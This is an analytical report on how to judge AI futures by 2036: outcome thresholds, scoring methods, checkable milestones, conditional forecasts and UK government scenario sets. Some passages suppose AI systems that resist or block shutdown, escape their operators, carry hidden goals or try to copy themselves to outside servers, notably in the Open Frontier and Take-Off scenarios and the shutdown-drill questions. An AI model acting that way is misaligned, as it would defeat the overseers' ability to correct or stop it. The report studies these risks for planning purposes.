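Other studies have set far lower thresholds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives more than 1 million deaths, or more than $100 billion in losses, as examples of a catastrophic outcome. Its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of reaching that level by 2030 under business as usual. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, set the threshold at 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage from a single event. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance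 of such an event by the end of 2050.

When a threshold joins two harms with "or", it sets a rough exchange rate between them. A threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion implies $100,000 per death, while one of 50 deaths or $100 billion implies $2 billion per death. Neither group of researchers meant to put a price on a life. $100 billion is less than a tenth of 1% of annual world output, so one large cyberattack could count as a catastrophe even if nobody died. An author who doesn't want that result should set separate thresholds for money and deaths.

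Elon University's canvass, *Being Human in 2035*, is the only one of these exercises with a ten-year horizon. In early 2025, the Imagining the Digital Future Center collected multiple-choice answers from nearly 300 technology experts and essays from nearly 200. The center calls the canvass nonscientific because the sample was not random. The experts judged whether each of 12 human capacities, such as empathy, thinking deeply and a sense of purpose, would change more for the worse or for the better by 2035. They were more negative than positive about nine of the 12. Half expected more negative than positive change in social and emotional intelligence. Elon University's *Technology experts worry about the future of being human* reports that some were hopeful about curiosity, decision-making and creativity.

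This wording has a clear baseline, because "change" means change from today. But it doesn't account for the size of the change, so a slight loss of patience and a collapse of empathy both count as more negative than positive.

### A veto or a weighted sum

Once each dimension has a result, the author has to combine the results. Under a *veto*, failure on any one dimension makes the whole outcome bad. Under a *weighted sum*, each dimension gets a score and a weight, and a high score on one can make up for a low score on another.

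Consider an imagined 2036. AI disasters have killed 2,000 people in ten years. The slowest operator took ten days to obey a shutdown order. One company holds 60% of the world's AI computing power. Median income is up by 60%, and hospitals got through a week without their main AI supplier. On a scale from 0 to 10, with 4 as the floor and 7 as the target, an author might score it like this:

| Dimension | Score | Weight | Score × weight |
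|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 9 | 30% | 2.70 |
| Human control | 6 | 20% | 1.20 |
| Spread of power | 2 | 15% | 0.30 |
| Welfare | 9 | 25% | 2.25 |
| Reversibility | 5 | 10% | 0.50 |
| Total | | 100% | 6.95 |

If 6 or more counts as good, the weighted sum makes this outcome comfortably good. Equal weights still give 6.2. The result would fall below 6 only if the spread of power had nearly a third of the total weight. The veto makes the outcome bad, because its score of 2 for the spread of power is below the floor. Boaz Barak's view that wealth under unelected rule is not a good future is a veto of this kind.

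The weighted sum has a serious flaw, which is that it can count a catastrophe as good. Suppose AI kills half of humanity, and the outcome scores 0 on survival but 9 on everything else because the survivors do so well. The total is 0.7 × 9, or 6.3, which counts as good. No sensible author would accept that, and raising the weight on survival only moves the problem to other cases.

Averaging also hides disagreement and risk. Grace and colleagues rank their respondents from most to least optimistic by a weighted sum of the five probabilities. If the weights were 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, a researcher who gave the best and worst outcomes a 50% chance each would score zero, and so would one who was certain of a neutral outcome.

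Vetoes ignore everything except the worst dimension. In the imagined 2036, the company could change the verdict by selling a fifth of its computers, but a cure for every cancer would not change it. Long lists of vetoes also mean that few outcomes count as good. If a world has a 90% chance of meeting each of five floors, and the chances are independent, it has a 59% chance of meeting them all, which falls to 35% with ten floors.

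A reasonable compromise is to keep a few low floors as vetoes and use the weighted sum to rank the worlds that clear them. Vetoes should cover damage that later gains could not repair. Mass death is the clearest case, followed closely by loss of control. A country can recover in the 2040s from a fall in income, so welfare may not need a veto. Worlds that clear every floor but miss a target can count as mixed.

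Regulators already use something like a veto for risk. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* notes that many risk-governance frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and normally require action, whatever the benefits. Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security experts it surveyed thought the risk of an AI catastrophe was at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. Unlike these thresholds, an outcome criterion applies to the result rather than the risk taken, so a world where people took a terrible risk and got lucky scores the same in 2036 as one that was safe all along. An author who wants to count that risk as bad has to say so separately.

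### Hard cases

**AI progress stalls and little changes.** Incomes grow by the usual 22%, there is no loss of control, and AI in 2036 is much like AI in 2026. This outcome is mixed because it meets every floor in the first table but misses the income target. If the target had been "no worse than 2026", the outcome would have counted as good, and an author who gave a 60% chance of a good outcome might mostly be predicting that little would change. AI Impacts' scale has no place for this case because its question assumes that advanced AI is built.

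**A pause holds but cures are delayed.** In this scenario, governments stop the development of more powerful AI in 2028 and keep the pause in place. Without it, a new treatment would have saved 500,000 lives a year from the start of 2034, so by the end of 2036, 1.5 million people have died who would have lived. The survival row leaves out these deaths because it counts only deaths that AI caused. As a result, the table looks almost the same for this world as for the stall.

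Judging whether the pause was worth it requires an estimate of the catastrophe it may have prevented. A catastrophe under the tournament's definition would kill about 830 million people. The expected number of lives saved would equal the number lost to the pause if it lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by 0.18 percentage points. Nobody in 2036 will be able to check whether it did. Expert opinion doesn't help much either. Portfolio reports that when AI Impacts asked researchers what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower.

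Average income can triple while most people lose their jobs. Suppose ten people each earn $40,000 a year. Eight lose their jobs and live on benefits of $20,000, while the other two own shares in AI companies and receive $520,000 each. The average has tripled to $120,000 but the median has halved to $20,000, which is why the welfare row uses the median.

In a harder version, the eight jobless people receive $60,000 each and the owners $360,000. Average income has still tripled, and the median is up by half. Whether this is good depends on why people valued their jobs. If they mainly worked for money, they are better off. But somebody now decides each year whether to keep paying them, and they can no longer strike. AI Impacts lists "economically powerless" and "struggle to find meaning" as separate worries about automation, and in 2023 more than 30% of respondents thought each deserved substantial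 or extreme concern. The criterion should also separate them, counting dependence on a payment that others can withdraw under the spread of power and loss of purpose under welfare, perhaps with a survey of life satisfaction alongside income.

**One country does well and others do not.** Suppose a country with 4% of the world's people and a quarter of its income becomes four times as rich, while incomes elsewhere stay the same. Average income worldwide rises by 75%, although 96% of people gain nothing. The worldwide median does not change, so it better reflects what happened to most people. But the median also would not change if the poorest tenth of humanity lost everything.

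A better minimum for a good outcome is that median income has not fallen in countries that together hold 90% of the world's people. Requiring every country to be better off doesn't work, because there will be a civil war somewhere unrelated to AI. The spread of power also needs another look, since a country that has become four times as rich may not need other countries' consent for much.

### Whose judgement counts

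Experts and the public differ, though not in a consistent direction. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey cited by Portfolio, 56% of AI experts expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. Elon University had the polling firm SSRS put its questions about 12 human capacities to 1,005 adults in July 2025, according to SSRS's *Public Views on Being Human in 2035*. The public expected more harm than good on all 12. For people's sense of individual agency, 49% expected more harm and 11% expected more good, according to Columbia Gorge News.

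The Forecasting Research Institute found that the public gave a 35% chance of an AI event killing 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050, while the median expert gave 62%. Many people apparently expect AI to make daily life worse without expecting it to cause a disaster. A criterion based only on deaths would leave out most of what they fear.

The people who write survey questions also influence what counts as good and bad. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the way AI Impacts framed its extinction question, and relays the criticism that a focus on speculative futures distracts from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* gives this some support, reporting that only 3% of researchers were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence.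 That finding is compatible with AI Impacts' results, because a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something likelier. But it means that a scale with extinction at one end reflects its author's priorities as well as the respondents'.

Who is asked can affect the answer even more than the wording of the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who had chosen to attend a Harvard talk on AI risk gave a mean estimate of 50.5% on nearly the same extinction question, about three times the researchers' figure.

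Asking a chatbot to score the scenario would hide these differences. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. Kauk thinks the models probably repeat what people have written, so their answers may suggest a consensus that doesn't exist.

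Whether hospitals could run without their AI supplier is a factual question that engineers should answer. How much that matters compared with a cure for cancer is a question about values, and a degree in machine learning gives no one special authority to answer it. The weights should therefore come from a wider group than engineers, including people outside the United States, where Pew and Elon both polled the public. The author should publish each group's weights separately, because an average would not represent any group's views.

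### Leaving good and bad out

Shell's planners mostly avoided labeling their scenarios good or bad, and there are sound reasons to do the same. Readers told that a scenario is good may forgive its unlikely steps, such as a treaty that every country signs within a month. Neutral scenarios are also easier to share. A trade union and an employers' federation can both plan for a 2036 in which AI does most office work, even if one dreads it and the other welcomes it. Standards also change. Someone in 2026 may see a close friendship with an AI as a sign of loneliness, but by 2036 most people might find it ordinary.

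An author's values still shape a scenario that isn't labelled good or bad. Someone who describes economic growth in detail and never mentions prisons has made a judgement about what matters, and readers will find that judgement harder to spot without the label. Governments also have to decide which futures to prevent, and they can't do that with scenarios that are all presented as equally welcome.

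Authors can get most of the benefit of neutrality by separating the writing from the scoring. They give each scenario a plain title, include every fact needed to apply the criterion, and let other people do the scoring. If half the readers give the spread of power a 2 and the other half an 8, either the text is vague about who can overrule whom or the readers want different things. Authors can usually find out which by asking them.

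## Turning outcomes into milestones that can be checked

A judge can apply an outcome criterion in December 2036, but by then it is too late to change the result. Governments and companies need to know sooner which outcome is becoming more likely, so authors add *milestones* with earlier dates. Like the thresholds in the criterion, these must be precise enough for an outsider to check.

### What AI can do, what it does and what has changed

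Take tax returns. Each of these could be a milestone on the way to 2036:

- By the end of 2028, an AI system prepares 1,000 ordinary tax returns with fewer mistakes than a qualified accountant would make.
- By the end of 2031, AI systems prepare half of all German tax returns, and no accountant looks at them.
- In 2034, German tax offices wrongly fine half as many people as they did in 2026.

The milestones concern what AI can do, how widely people use it, and how it has affected them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) studies expert opinion under the same three headings, which it calls capabilities, adoption and impact.

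Capability is the easiest to measure. A tester can score a system on the 1,000 returns in a day, and somebody else can repeat the test. Use is harder to measure because the finance ministry would have to find out who prepared each return and decide whether to count one that an accountant only skimmed. Effects on people take the longest to measure, since appeals against fines can take years. They are also hard to attribute to AI, because the number of wrongful fines might fall for another reason, such as a simpler tax code.

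Unfortunately, capability also has the least to do with whether the decade goes well. The same system could help honest people avoid fines or help rich people hide their money. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja asks whether AI systems will meaningfully outperform most trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events by the end of November 2026. If they do, a foreign minister could use the forecasts to prevent a war or to choose when to start one, or might never read them.

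Capability milestones are still useful for ruling things out. If no AI system can do most office jobs in 2033, AI hasn't replaced most office workers. They are also popular. AI 2027, for example, tells a story that moves through stages of capability. An author who uses a capability milestone should follow it with one about use and another about effects.

### Alexander's definitions

The terms Scott Alexander defined on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026 range from what AI can do to how people react to it, and some are much easier to check than others.

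| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| AGI | AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs |
| Diffusion gap | The time from AI that *could* do 90% of knowledge-work jobs until AI *does* half of knowledge-work jobs |
| Superhuman gap | The time from AGI until AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields |
| Point of no return | The point after which, if an AI wanted to eliminate humanity, humans would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping it |
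| Warning shot | A specific AI-related disaster or near-disaster that scares people about AI safety as much as terrorism did after 9/11 or COVID did in March 2020 |

AGI in this sense is a capability, and the diffusion gap lasts until people actually use it. Before then, companies have to release the AI, get it past regulators and train it for particular jobs. In the scenario Alexander thinks most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and AI does more than half of jobs by the late 2030s. A judge in December 2036 might therefore find that AGI has arrived but the diffusion gap has not ended.

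Anyone using the 90% figure also has to decide whether it means 90% of the kinds of job or 90% of workers. Suppose a country has ten kinds of knowledge-work job, and one of them, teaching, employs a quarter of all knowledge workers. AI that could do every job except teaching would count as AGI by kinds of job, but not by workers, because it could do the work of only 75% of them.

The end of the superhuman gap doesn't require one AI that excels at everything. A physics AI smarter than Einstein and a music AI smarter than Mozart would both count towards the 90% of fields. Physicists could check the first by giving it problems nobody has solved. It is hard to see how anyone would check the second, since listeners could argue about it indefinitely.

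According to Alexander, we pass the point of no return when AI could eliminate humanity immediately, or when it controls so much of the government and the economy that people can no longer coordinate to leave a path to that outcome. Alexander adds in a footnote that the AI must also be able to survive, which means having a plan to produce power and run data centres once humans are gone.

Nobody could observe this point directly, because it depends on what would happen if an AI had a goal it may never have. People might pass it in 2034 without noticing if the AI systems around them were friendly. But the footnote suggests an indirect check. Inspectors could count the power stations and chip factories that have run for a year without a human on site. A count of zero would be reassuring, at least about an AI that intended to keep running after humans were gone.

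A warning shot depends on public fear, which pollsters can measure. An author might require that, within three months of an incident, 40% of adults in at least three large countries name AI as the threat that worries them most. The drawback is that public fear may not match the danger. Alexander points out that companies and news media can dismiss small failures, such as a self-driving car crash, as normal bugs, whatever the AI's motives were. The test would also miss a nearly fatal incident that a company kept quiet, and it might count a harmless incident if there were a terrifying video of it.

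### AI Pathways

Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* is a rare attempt to attach milestones to hopeful scenarios. Foresight, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, published it in August 2025. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote two scenarios that run to 2035, after interviewing researchers and technologists including the economist Anton Korinek and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Foresight Institute's *Two New AI Futures Mapped Out* offers the scenarios as starting points for critique, "not predictions or endorsements".

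In the *Tool AI* scenario, people build powerful systems that assist them and have little ability to act alone. These systems, many of them narrow, deliver much of what people hope to get from AGI. National and regional funds own shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories, and pay dividends to citizens.

The other scenario, *d/acc*, is named for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration. Many separate groups advance technology, and they favour kinds that protect people. Communities run small power grids that earn money by trading electricity and can disconnect from the main grid during an outage. Local farms and seed co-operatives supplement large-scale agriculture. One drawback is that rich communities can afford backup power for several days while poor ones remain vulnerable.

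None of these features is a milestone until it has a date and a threshold. With invented numbers, four of them could become:

| Scenario | Feature | Possible milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | Citizens own a share of AI | By the end of 2032, public funds in five countries have paid every adult a dividend from AI or robotics shares |
| Tool AI | Systems assist people and don't act alone | By the end of 2033, the United States, China and the European Union all require a person to approve any payment above $10,000 that an AI system makes |
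| d/acc | Local grids keep running in an outage | By the end of 2033, a fifth of India's hospitals can run for three days without the national grid |
| d/acc | Only rich places have good backup | At the end of 2033, hospitals in the richest tenth of Indian districts can run five times as long without the grid as those in the poorest tenth |

Writing a milestone this precisely can expose a weak step in the story. In a comment on Foresight Institute's announcement, one reader objected that batteries are too expensive for storing several days' worth of electricity, although cheaper large-scale methods exist, such as pumping water uphill. The problem would have been harder to notice if the milestone had been only "local grids become more resilient," with no mention of three days.

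The Tool AI scenario is harder to check. Nearly every expert whom Petrini and Erkers interviewed preferred such a future, at least for the near term. One of the organisers said people seemed to see it as a way to keep the option of building AGI later, once society was better prepared. So if few AI systems act alone in 2035, that could mean that people chose to wait, as in the scenario, or that nobody managed to build systems that work alone. To tell which, a judge needs to test whether the best systems can work alone, as well as count how many are allowed to.

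Foresight also worked with Metaculus, a website where people forecast the answers to dated questions, to publish questions about key milestones in each scenario. The scenarios run to 2035, but Metaculus accepts forecasts on these questions only until 2030, so forecasters can't update their answers there during the last five years. Eight people shared a $5,000 prize for the most insightful comments. The contest ended in November 2025, long before most of the forecasts could be checked. Rewarding good reasoning is sensible when the answers are years away, but it doesn't show who forecasts well.

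The two futures can also overlap. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025), Erkers discusses how to combine them and presents both as alternatives to a default race towards AGI. More local power grids would be a sign of d/acc but not evidence against Tool AI. Milestones are more useful if they would be likely in one of these futures and unlikely in the race.

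### Making "AI cures most cancer" checkable

Checking this hope requires deciding what AI must have done and what counts as a cure. Two prediction markets on approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) differ on the role AI must have played. In *The FDA will approve an AI developed cure*, a treatment can count if the drug company credits AI with key steps in discovering it. In *How many AI-generated drugs will be approved by the FDA*, AI must have helped to create the molecule itself. A drug that chemists designed by hand after AI found the protein to target could count in the first market but not in the second.

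Under the rules of the market on cures, a cure must work more than half the time, without continuing treatment, against an illness that at least a million people have and that previously had no cure. In one copy of the market, traders gave a 55% chance that the FDA would approve such a cure before 2030. A cure for one virus would be enough, which would be a wonderful result but far less than curing most cancer.

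A question closer to the original hope might be:

Will the age-adjusted US cancer death rate for 2036 be no more than half the rate for 2026? The answer depends on the first final 2036 figure that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention publishes before the end of 2038. If the agency has changed its method, the 2026 figure is recalculated using the new method. If that is impossible, the question is void.

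This milestone is easy to check, but it no longer mentions AI. Deaths would also fall if fewer people smoked. Suppose the death rate was already falling by 1.5% a year, which would lower it by 14% over the decade. Halving it would take a fall of almost 7% a year, so if it did halve, that would be good evidence that something new had happened. Showing that AI was responsible would take further research.

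The question also drops the word "cure", so a person who lives with cancer for 20 years and dies of something else counts the same as a person whose cancer disappeared. It leaves out everyone outside the United States. Even a very effective treatment would barely affect deaths in 2036 if the FDA approved it late in 2035.

An author can detect progress that comes late in the ten years by choosing an earlier milestone in drug development. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the FDA accept an Investigational New Drug (IND) application* asks whether, by 31 December 2035, the FDA will accept an application to begin testing a new drug in people when all the preclinical evidence comes from computer simulations. Regulators generally treat such evidence as a supplement to laboratory and animal studies. Acceptance would show that they had come to trust the simulations, even if the drug had not yet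 cured anyone.

### Making "humans lose control" checkable

Failure is harder to turn into a question because it may leave nobody alive to answer it or collect on a winning bet. *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* avoids this by assuming survival and having traders bet on the explanation. The options include an international moratorium, an "AI winter" in which progress stalls, and a benign superintelligence. At the end of 2035, somebody will choose the primary reason, using public evidence and expert consensus as far as possible. But experts may not agree, just as they still disagree about why the Cold War ended without a nuclear war, so traders are partly betting on the opinion of whoever decides.

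A question about loss of control that requires less judgement would be:

By 31 December 2036, will any AI system have kept running for more than 30 days after a court or government ordered its operator to shut it down? The answer is yes if a published court ruling or official inquiry in a G20 country has reported such a case by the end of 2037, and no otherwise. A case counts whatever the reason for the delay, unless a higher court suspended the order.

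A company that defied a judge's order to switch off its AI would produce a "yes", even if the AI would not have resisted. Excluding such cases would require an inquiry to establish whether the company or the AI was responsible.

The false "no" is worse, because the answer would be "no" whether people had full control or none. In a country that can't run its hospitals without AI, no sensible court would order a shutdown, so there would be no disobedience to report. If AI systems controlled the government, they could also prevent an inquiry.

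One solution is to ask for proof of control: *By 31 December 2035, will at least ten governments have published the results of a drill in which they shut down an AI system running a major public service and kept the service going for 24 hours?* If nobody publishes anything, the answer is "no" and people have a reason to worry. This version is also imperfect, because a government could choose an easy service and warn the staff weeks ahead, and an AI that shuts down in a drill might not do so when the order is permanent.

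Resolving any question worth asking will still take some judgement. *Long list of AI questions*, which recommended questions to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, calls the boundary between questions fit for a forecasting tournament and those that nobody could resolve with reasonable effort "fairly arbitrary". An author can name a small panel in advance and agree that its majority will decide borderline cases.

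### How milestones go wrong

Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems, become less useful over time. Khoja gave an 85% chance that an AI system would score over 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, by the end of August 2026. Six months before that deadline, OpenAI announced that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that the leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI had also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions.

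That is about 82 faulty problems. A first-rate programmer who had never seen the benchmark could fail all of them, solve all the others, and score only 83.6%. To score over 90%, a model would have to pass at least 33 of the 82, which it might do because it had seen the expected answers in training. So past a certain point, a higher score could reflect memory instead of skill. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

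METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. Alexander relied partly on METR's graph of this measure when he estimated how soon AGI might arrive. But METR warns of a different limit in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), where it says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

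To find the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, testers need tasks that it often fails. If the longest tasks take a person 16 hours and a new system completes 80% of them, its time horizon must be longer than 16 hours, but the results can't show whether it is 30 hours or 100. A milestone such as "a time horizon of one working month by 2030" therefore depends on somebody creating month-long tasks, and probably on paying skilled people to spend a month on each.

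Describing the work is safer than naming the test. A milestone could read, "By the end of 2030, an AI system completes, without help, at least 10 of 20 software projects that each took a professional a month. An outside body chose the projects after the developers had finished training the system." Checking this costs more than reading a number off a website, but the milestone will still be meaningful if METR changes its method.

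Milestones, like outcome thresholds, can miss what they are meant to track. For example, the number of wrongful tax fines would halve if the German tax office stopped checking half the returns, so the author should also watch how much tax people owe but don't pay.

Finally, a milestone can be measurable and still fit both the good and the bad scenario. Dividends from AI shares are part of the Tool AI future, but they could just as easily appear in the bad 2036 at the start of this report, where four companies own nearly all the AI and might pay dividends to keep people from complaining.

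### Using conditional forecasts to choose milestones

A *conditional forecast* is the probability of one event if another happens. Authors can use such forecasts to find out in advance which milestones would distinguish their scenarios.

Suppose an author thinks the good and bad scenarios are equally likely. She estimates a 60% chance that a government will hold a successful shutdown drill at a power company by 2032 in the good scenario, and a 15% chance in the bad one. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, she would then expect such a drill in 300 of the 500 good ones and 75 of the 500 bad ones. If a successful drill takes place by 2032, the chance of the good scenario rises to 300 out of 375, or 80%. If none does, 200 good worlds and 425 bad ones remain, so the chance falls to 32%.

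She can do the same for other milestones and work out how far each would shift her view on average:

| Milestone | Chance in the good scenario | Chance in the bad scenario | Good scenario if it happens | Good scenario if it doesn't | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does half of all office work by 2034 | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| A successful shutdown drill at a power company by 2032 | 60% | 15% | 80% | 32% | 22.5 points |
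| An AI system blocks its own shutdown at a power company by 2032 | 1% | 10% | 9% | 52% | 4.5 points |

Office work doesn't help distinguish the scenarios here, though it is probably what newspapers would watch. An AI blocking its own shutdown would be the most alarming news, but it probably won't happen by 2032 even in the bad scenario, so its absence would hardly reassure anyone. The drill is five times as informative on average as watching for a blocked shutdown, because the author would learn something from either result.

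If 2032 passes without a drill, she can next ask how much it would matter if parliament passed a law by 2034 requiring hospitals to have a backup for their AI. Say this happens in 100 of the 200 good worlds that remain and 85 of the 425 bad ones. The chance of the good scenario would rise from 32% to 54% with the law and fall to 23% without it.

A branching set of questions like this is called a *conditional tree*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* describes a study that asked experts to produce them. From May 2022 to October 2023, the institute worked with 21 AI experts and a group of highly skilled generalist forecasters, and used interviews to find the events that the experts' views about AI risk depended on. Eight superforecasters then estimated how each answer would change their probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The institute used these estimates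 to calculate each question's *value of information*, a more formal version of the average shift in the table.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the average tree question with an answer due in 2030 was nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. If the two sets were equally informative, a result like this would occur by chance about one time in 40. In August 2024, Metaculus opened ten questions from the project to the public (*Conditional Trees*, 2024).

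The result is encouraging, but it comes from only eight people. The study measured how much the forecasters *expected* to change their minds, so if they are wrong about what leads to extinction, a question could score highly and still mislead everyone. For a ten-year outcome, it would be worth asking people who disagree strongly to fill in the table separately, because a milestone is better if both optimists and pessimists find it informative.

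Conditional forecasts also don't show what *causes* a good outcome. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute ran an earlier workshop, also called AI Pathways, that tried to find the best ways to steer towards a good future. Metaculus says the organisers started with four possible states of the world in 2030, asked experts about developments related to them, and combined the scenarios with probability forecasts. Policymakers also need to know which of those developments would help cause a good outcome. Shutdown drills, for example, may be common in the good scenario because competent governments hold them, and that competence may be what keeps people safe. If an incompetent government staged a drill just to reach the milestone, a good outcome would look more likely without becoming much more likely.

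## Building a set of scenarios from a few uncertain factors

Milestones can show which scenario is coming true only if someone has already described it. One good scenario and one bad one are of little use to a government if 2036 looks like neither. To cover more possibilities, planners pick a few *critical uncertainties*, which are factors that greatly affect the outcome and whose direction nobody knows. They then combine these into a set of scenarios, usually through *morphological analysis*, in which they list the possible values of each factor, write out the combinations and remove any that are inconsistent.

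### Eight combinations

Suppose an author picks three factors for December 2036: whether AI can do most office work, whether it actually does most of it, and whether four companies or forty own the strongest systems. Each factor has two values, so there are eight combinations.

| | Able to do most office work? | Does most office work? | Owners | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Four | Keep |
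| 2 | Yes | Yes | Forty | Keep |
| 3 | Yes | No | Four | Keep |
| 4 | Yes | No | Forty | Strike out as implausible |
| 5 | No | Yes | Four | Strike out as impossible |
| 6 | No | Yes | Forty | Strike out as impossible |
| 7 | No | No | Four | Merge with 8 |
| 8 | No | No | Forty | Merge with 7 |

Combinations 5 and 6 are self-contradictory. Combination 4 drops out because forty rival owners would undercut one another until AI cost far less than staff, and most employers would then switch to it. With only four owners, the price could stay close to a salary, so combination 3 stays. Combinations 7 and 8 both make sense, but the author doesn't think the ownership of weaker AI matters enough to justify separate scenarios, so they count as one, which leaves four scenarios in total.

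None of the four combinations is good or bad yet. Combination 1 could be a country where nobody can switch the systems off, or one where parliament can do so at any time. Adding the ability to shut the systems down as a fourth factor would capture that difference and double the number of combinations to 16.

Removing combination 4 is the easiest deletion to dispute, because laws, unions or customers who want to talk to a person could keep AI out of offices however cheap it became. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of futures for British policymakers, similarly assumes that more capable AI leads to wider use, but warns that legal and cultural barriers could prove this wrong. Authors should publish their reason for each deletion, so that anyone who disagrees can put the combination back.

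### From 32 combinations to five

The office, which advises British ministers on science, first used the method in 2023, with help from more than 70 experts. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes four steps:

1. The team listed 27 uncertainties, such as whether AI will improve itself and how much conflict there will be in the world. They grouped these into five critical uncertainties: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation.
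2. They described two extreme outcomes for each. For capability, one extreme was gradual improvement in systems that respond to requests under human oversight. The other was an early AGI that can set its own goals.
3. Five factors with two outcomes each give 2⁵, or 32, combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other one and removed combinations that were implausible or incoherent, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting.
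4. The team wrote a full story for each of the five and put back the detail that the extremes had left out.

Comparing outcomes in pairs saves work because ruling out one pair removes every combination that contains it. If very capable AI and very low use can't occur together, all eight combinations that include both can be dropped, whatever happens to access, safety and cooperation.

The office calls its extremes "an unrealistically binary simplification". The 2026 set scores each factor from 1 to 5. It also has six factors instead of five, because the team responded to reviewers' comments by separating the number of people who use AI from what happens to their jobs. In principle, this allows 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. That is too many scenarios for anyone to read, but there are only 375 possible pairs of scores on two different factors, and each impossible pair rules out 625 combinations.

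### The five scenarios of 2026

The scores run from the lowest plausible value for 2030 to the highest. A capability score of 1 still means AI much better than today's, and a job displacement score of 5 means AI mostly replaces workers instead of helping them.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
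| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

*Slow Burn* would disappoint investors and relieve most employees. AI shares fall in 2028, which slows British growth for a while but doesn't cause a recession. Nurses and teachers mostly keep their jobs. Junior programmers, accountants and customer service staff do worse, and those who change careers often accept much lower pay. The outcome is mixed because little goes badly wrong, but AI hardly adds to growth.

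In *Open Frontier*, AI is no more capable than in Slow Burn, but "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, have nearly caught up with the models that companies keep private. Small businesses get cheap AI, and countries that don't want to depend on the United States benefit too. So do criminals, because attacks generally outpace defences. Occasionally an AI system escapes its operators, gathers resources and evades shutdown. An author who treats loss of control as disqualifying would call this future bad, even though the economy does better than in Slow Burn.

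*Augmented Growth* is the best of the five scenarios for Britain. People still supervise most tasks, unemployment is stable, wages rise and patients get better care. Its main weaknesses are that many workers can't do their jobs when the AI fails, and that governments suspect one another of cheating on shared safety standards.

AI is just as capable in *Transformation Economy*, and patients benefit in the same way. But two American companies dominate the market, and only half the people who lose their jobs to AI find new ones. British families then spend so much less that AI adds almost nothing to the country's growth. An unemployed solicitor in Leeds would not call this a good outcome, though a shareholder in either company reasonably could.

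*Take-Off* is the worst scenario, even though it has the fastest growth and the most scientific progress. The leading AI system accidentally acquired hidden goals during training and now controls critical systems. People have some warning, including a leaked memo suggesting that the system tried to copy itself to an outside server, but each incident looks isolated and each fix seems to work. Someone judging the outcome in 2030 from ordinary records would find high unemployment and an economic boom, and might call it mixed.

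All five scenarios stop at 2030, with a short outlook to 2040, so an author with a ten-year horizon has to extend them, which may change whether some of them count as good or bad. In Augmented Growth, the economy could grow by up to a third during the 2030s, or about 2.9% a year. But the office warns that the laws and habits that keep people involved in most tasks may not last, so a future that looks good in 2030 could have mass unemployment by 2036.

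### Why Britain does nothing in these futures

The team left new UK government policies out of the scenarios so that officials could test policies against them. Suppose an official wants to know whether a retraining scheme would help in the Transformation Economy scenario. If the scenario already included such a scheme, its unemployment figures would reflect the benefit, and the official would count it twice. Because the scenario leaves the scheme out, its figures show the unemployment that the scheme would have to reduce.

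The Department of Health and Social Care took the three scenarios in the set with the most capable AI, extended them further into the future and looked for actions that would work in all of them.

The assumption that the government will do nothing until 2030 makes the scenarios gloomier than they need to be. Most of the experts consulted in 2023 thought a good outcome would require government action, so the Government Office for Science deliberately included no largely favourable scenario. It also admitted that the government was very unlikely to do nothing for that long. Members of the public who discussed the scenarios found risks easier to imagine than opportunities, probably in part because all five scenarios were difficult.

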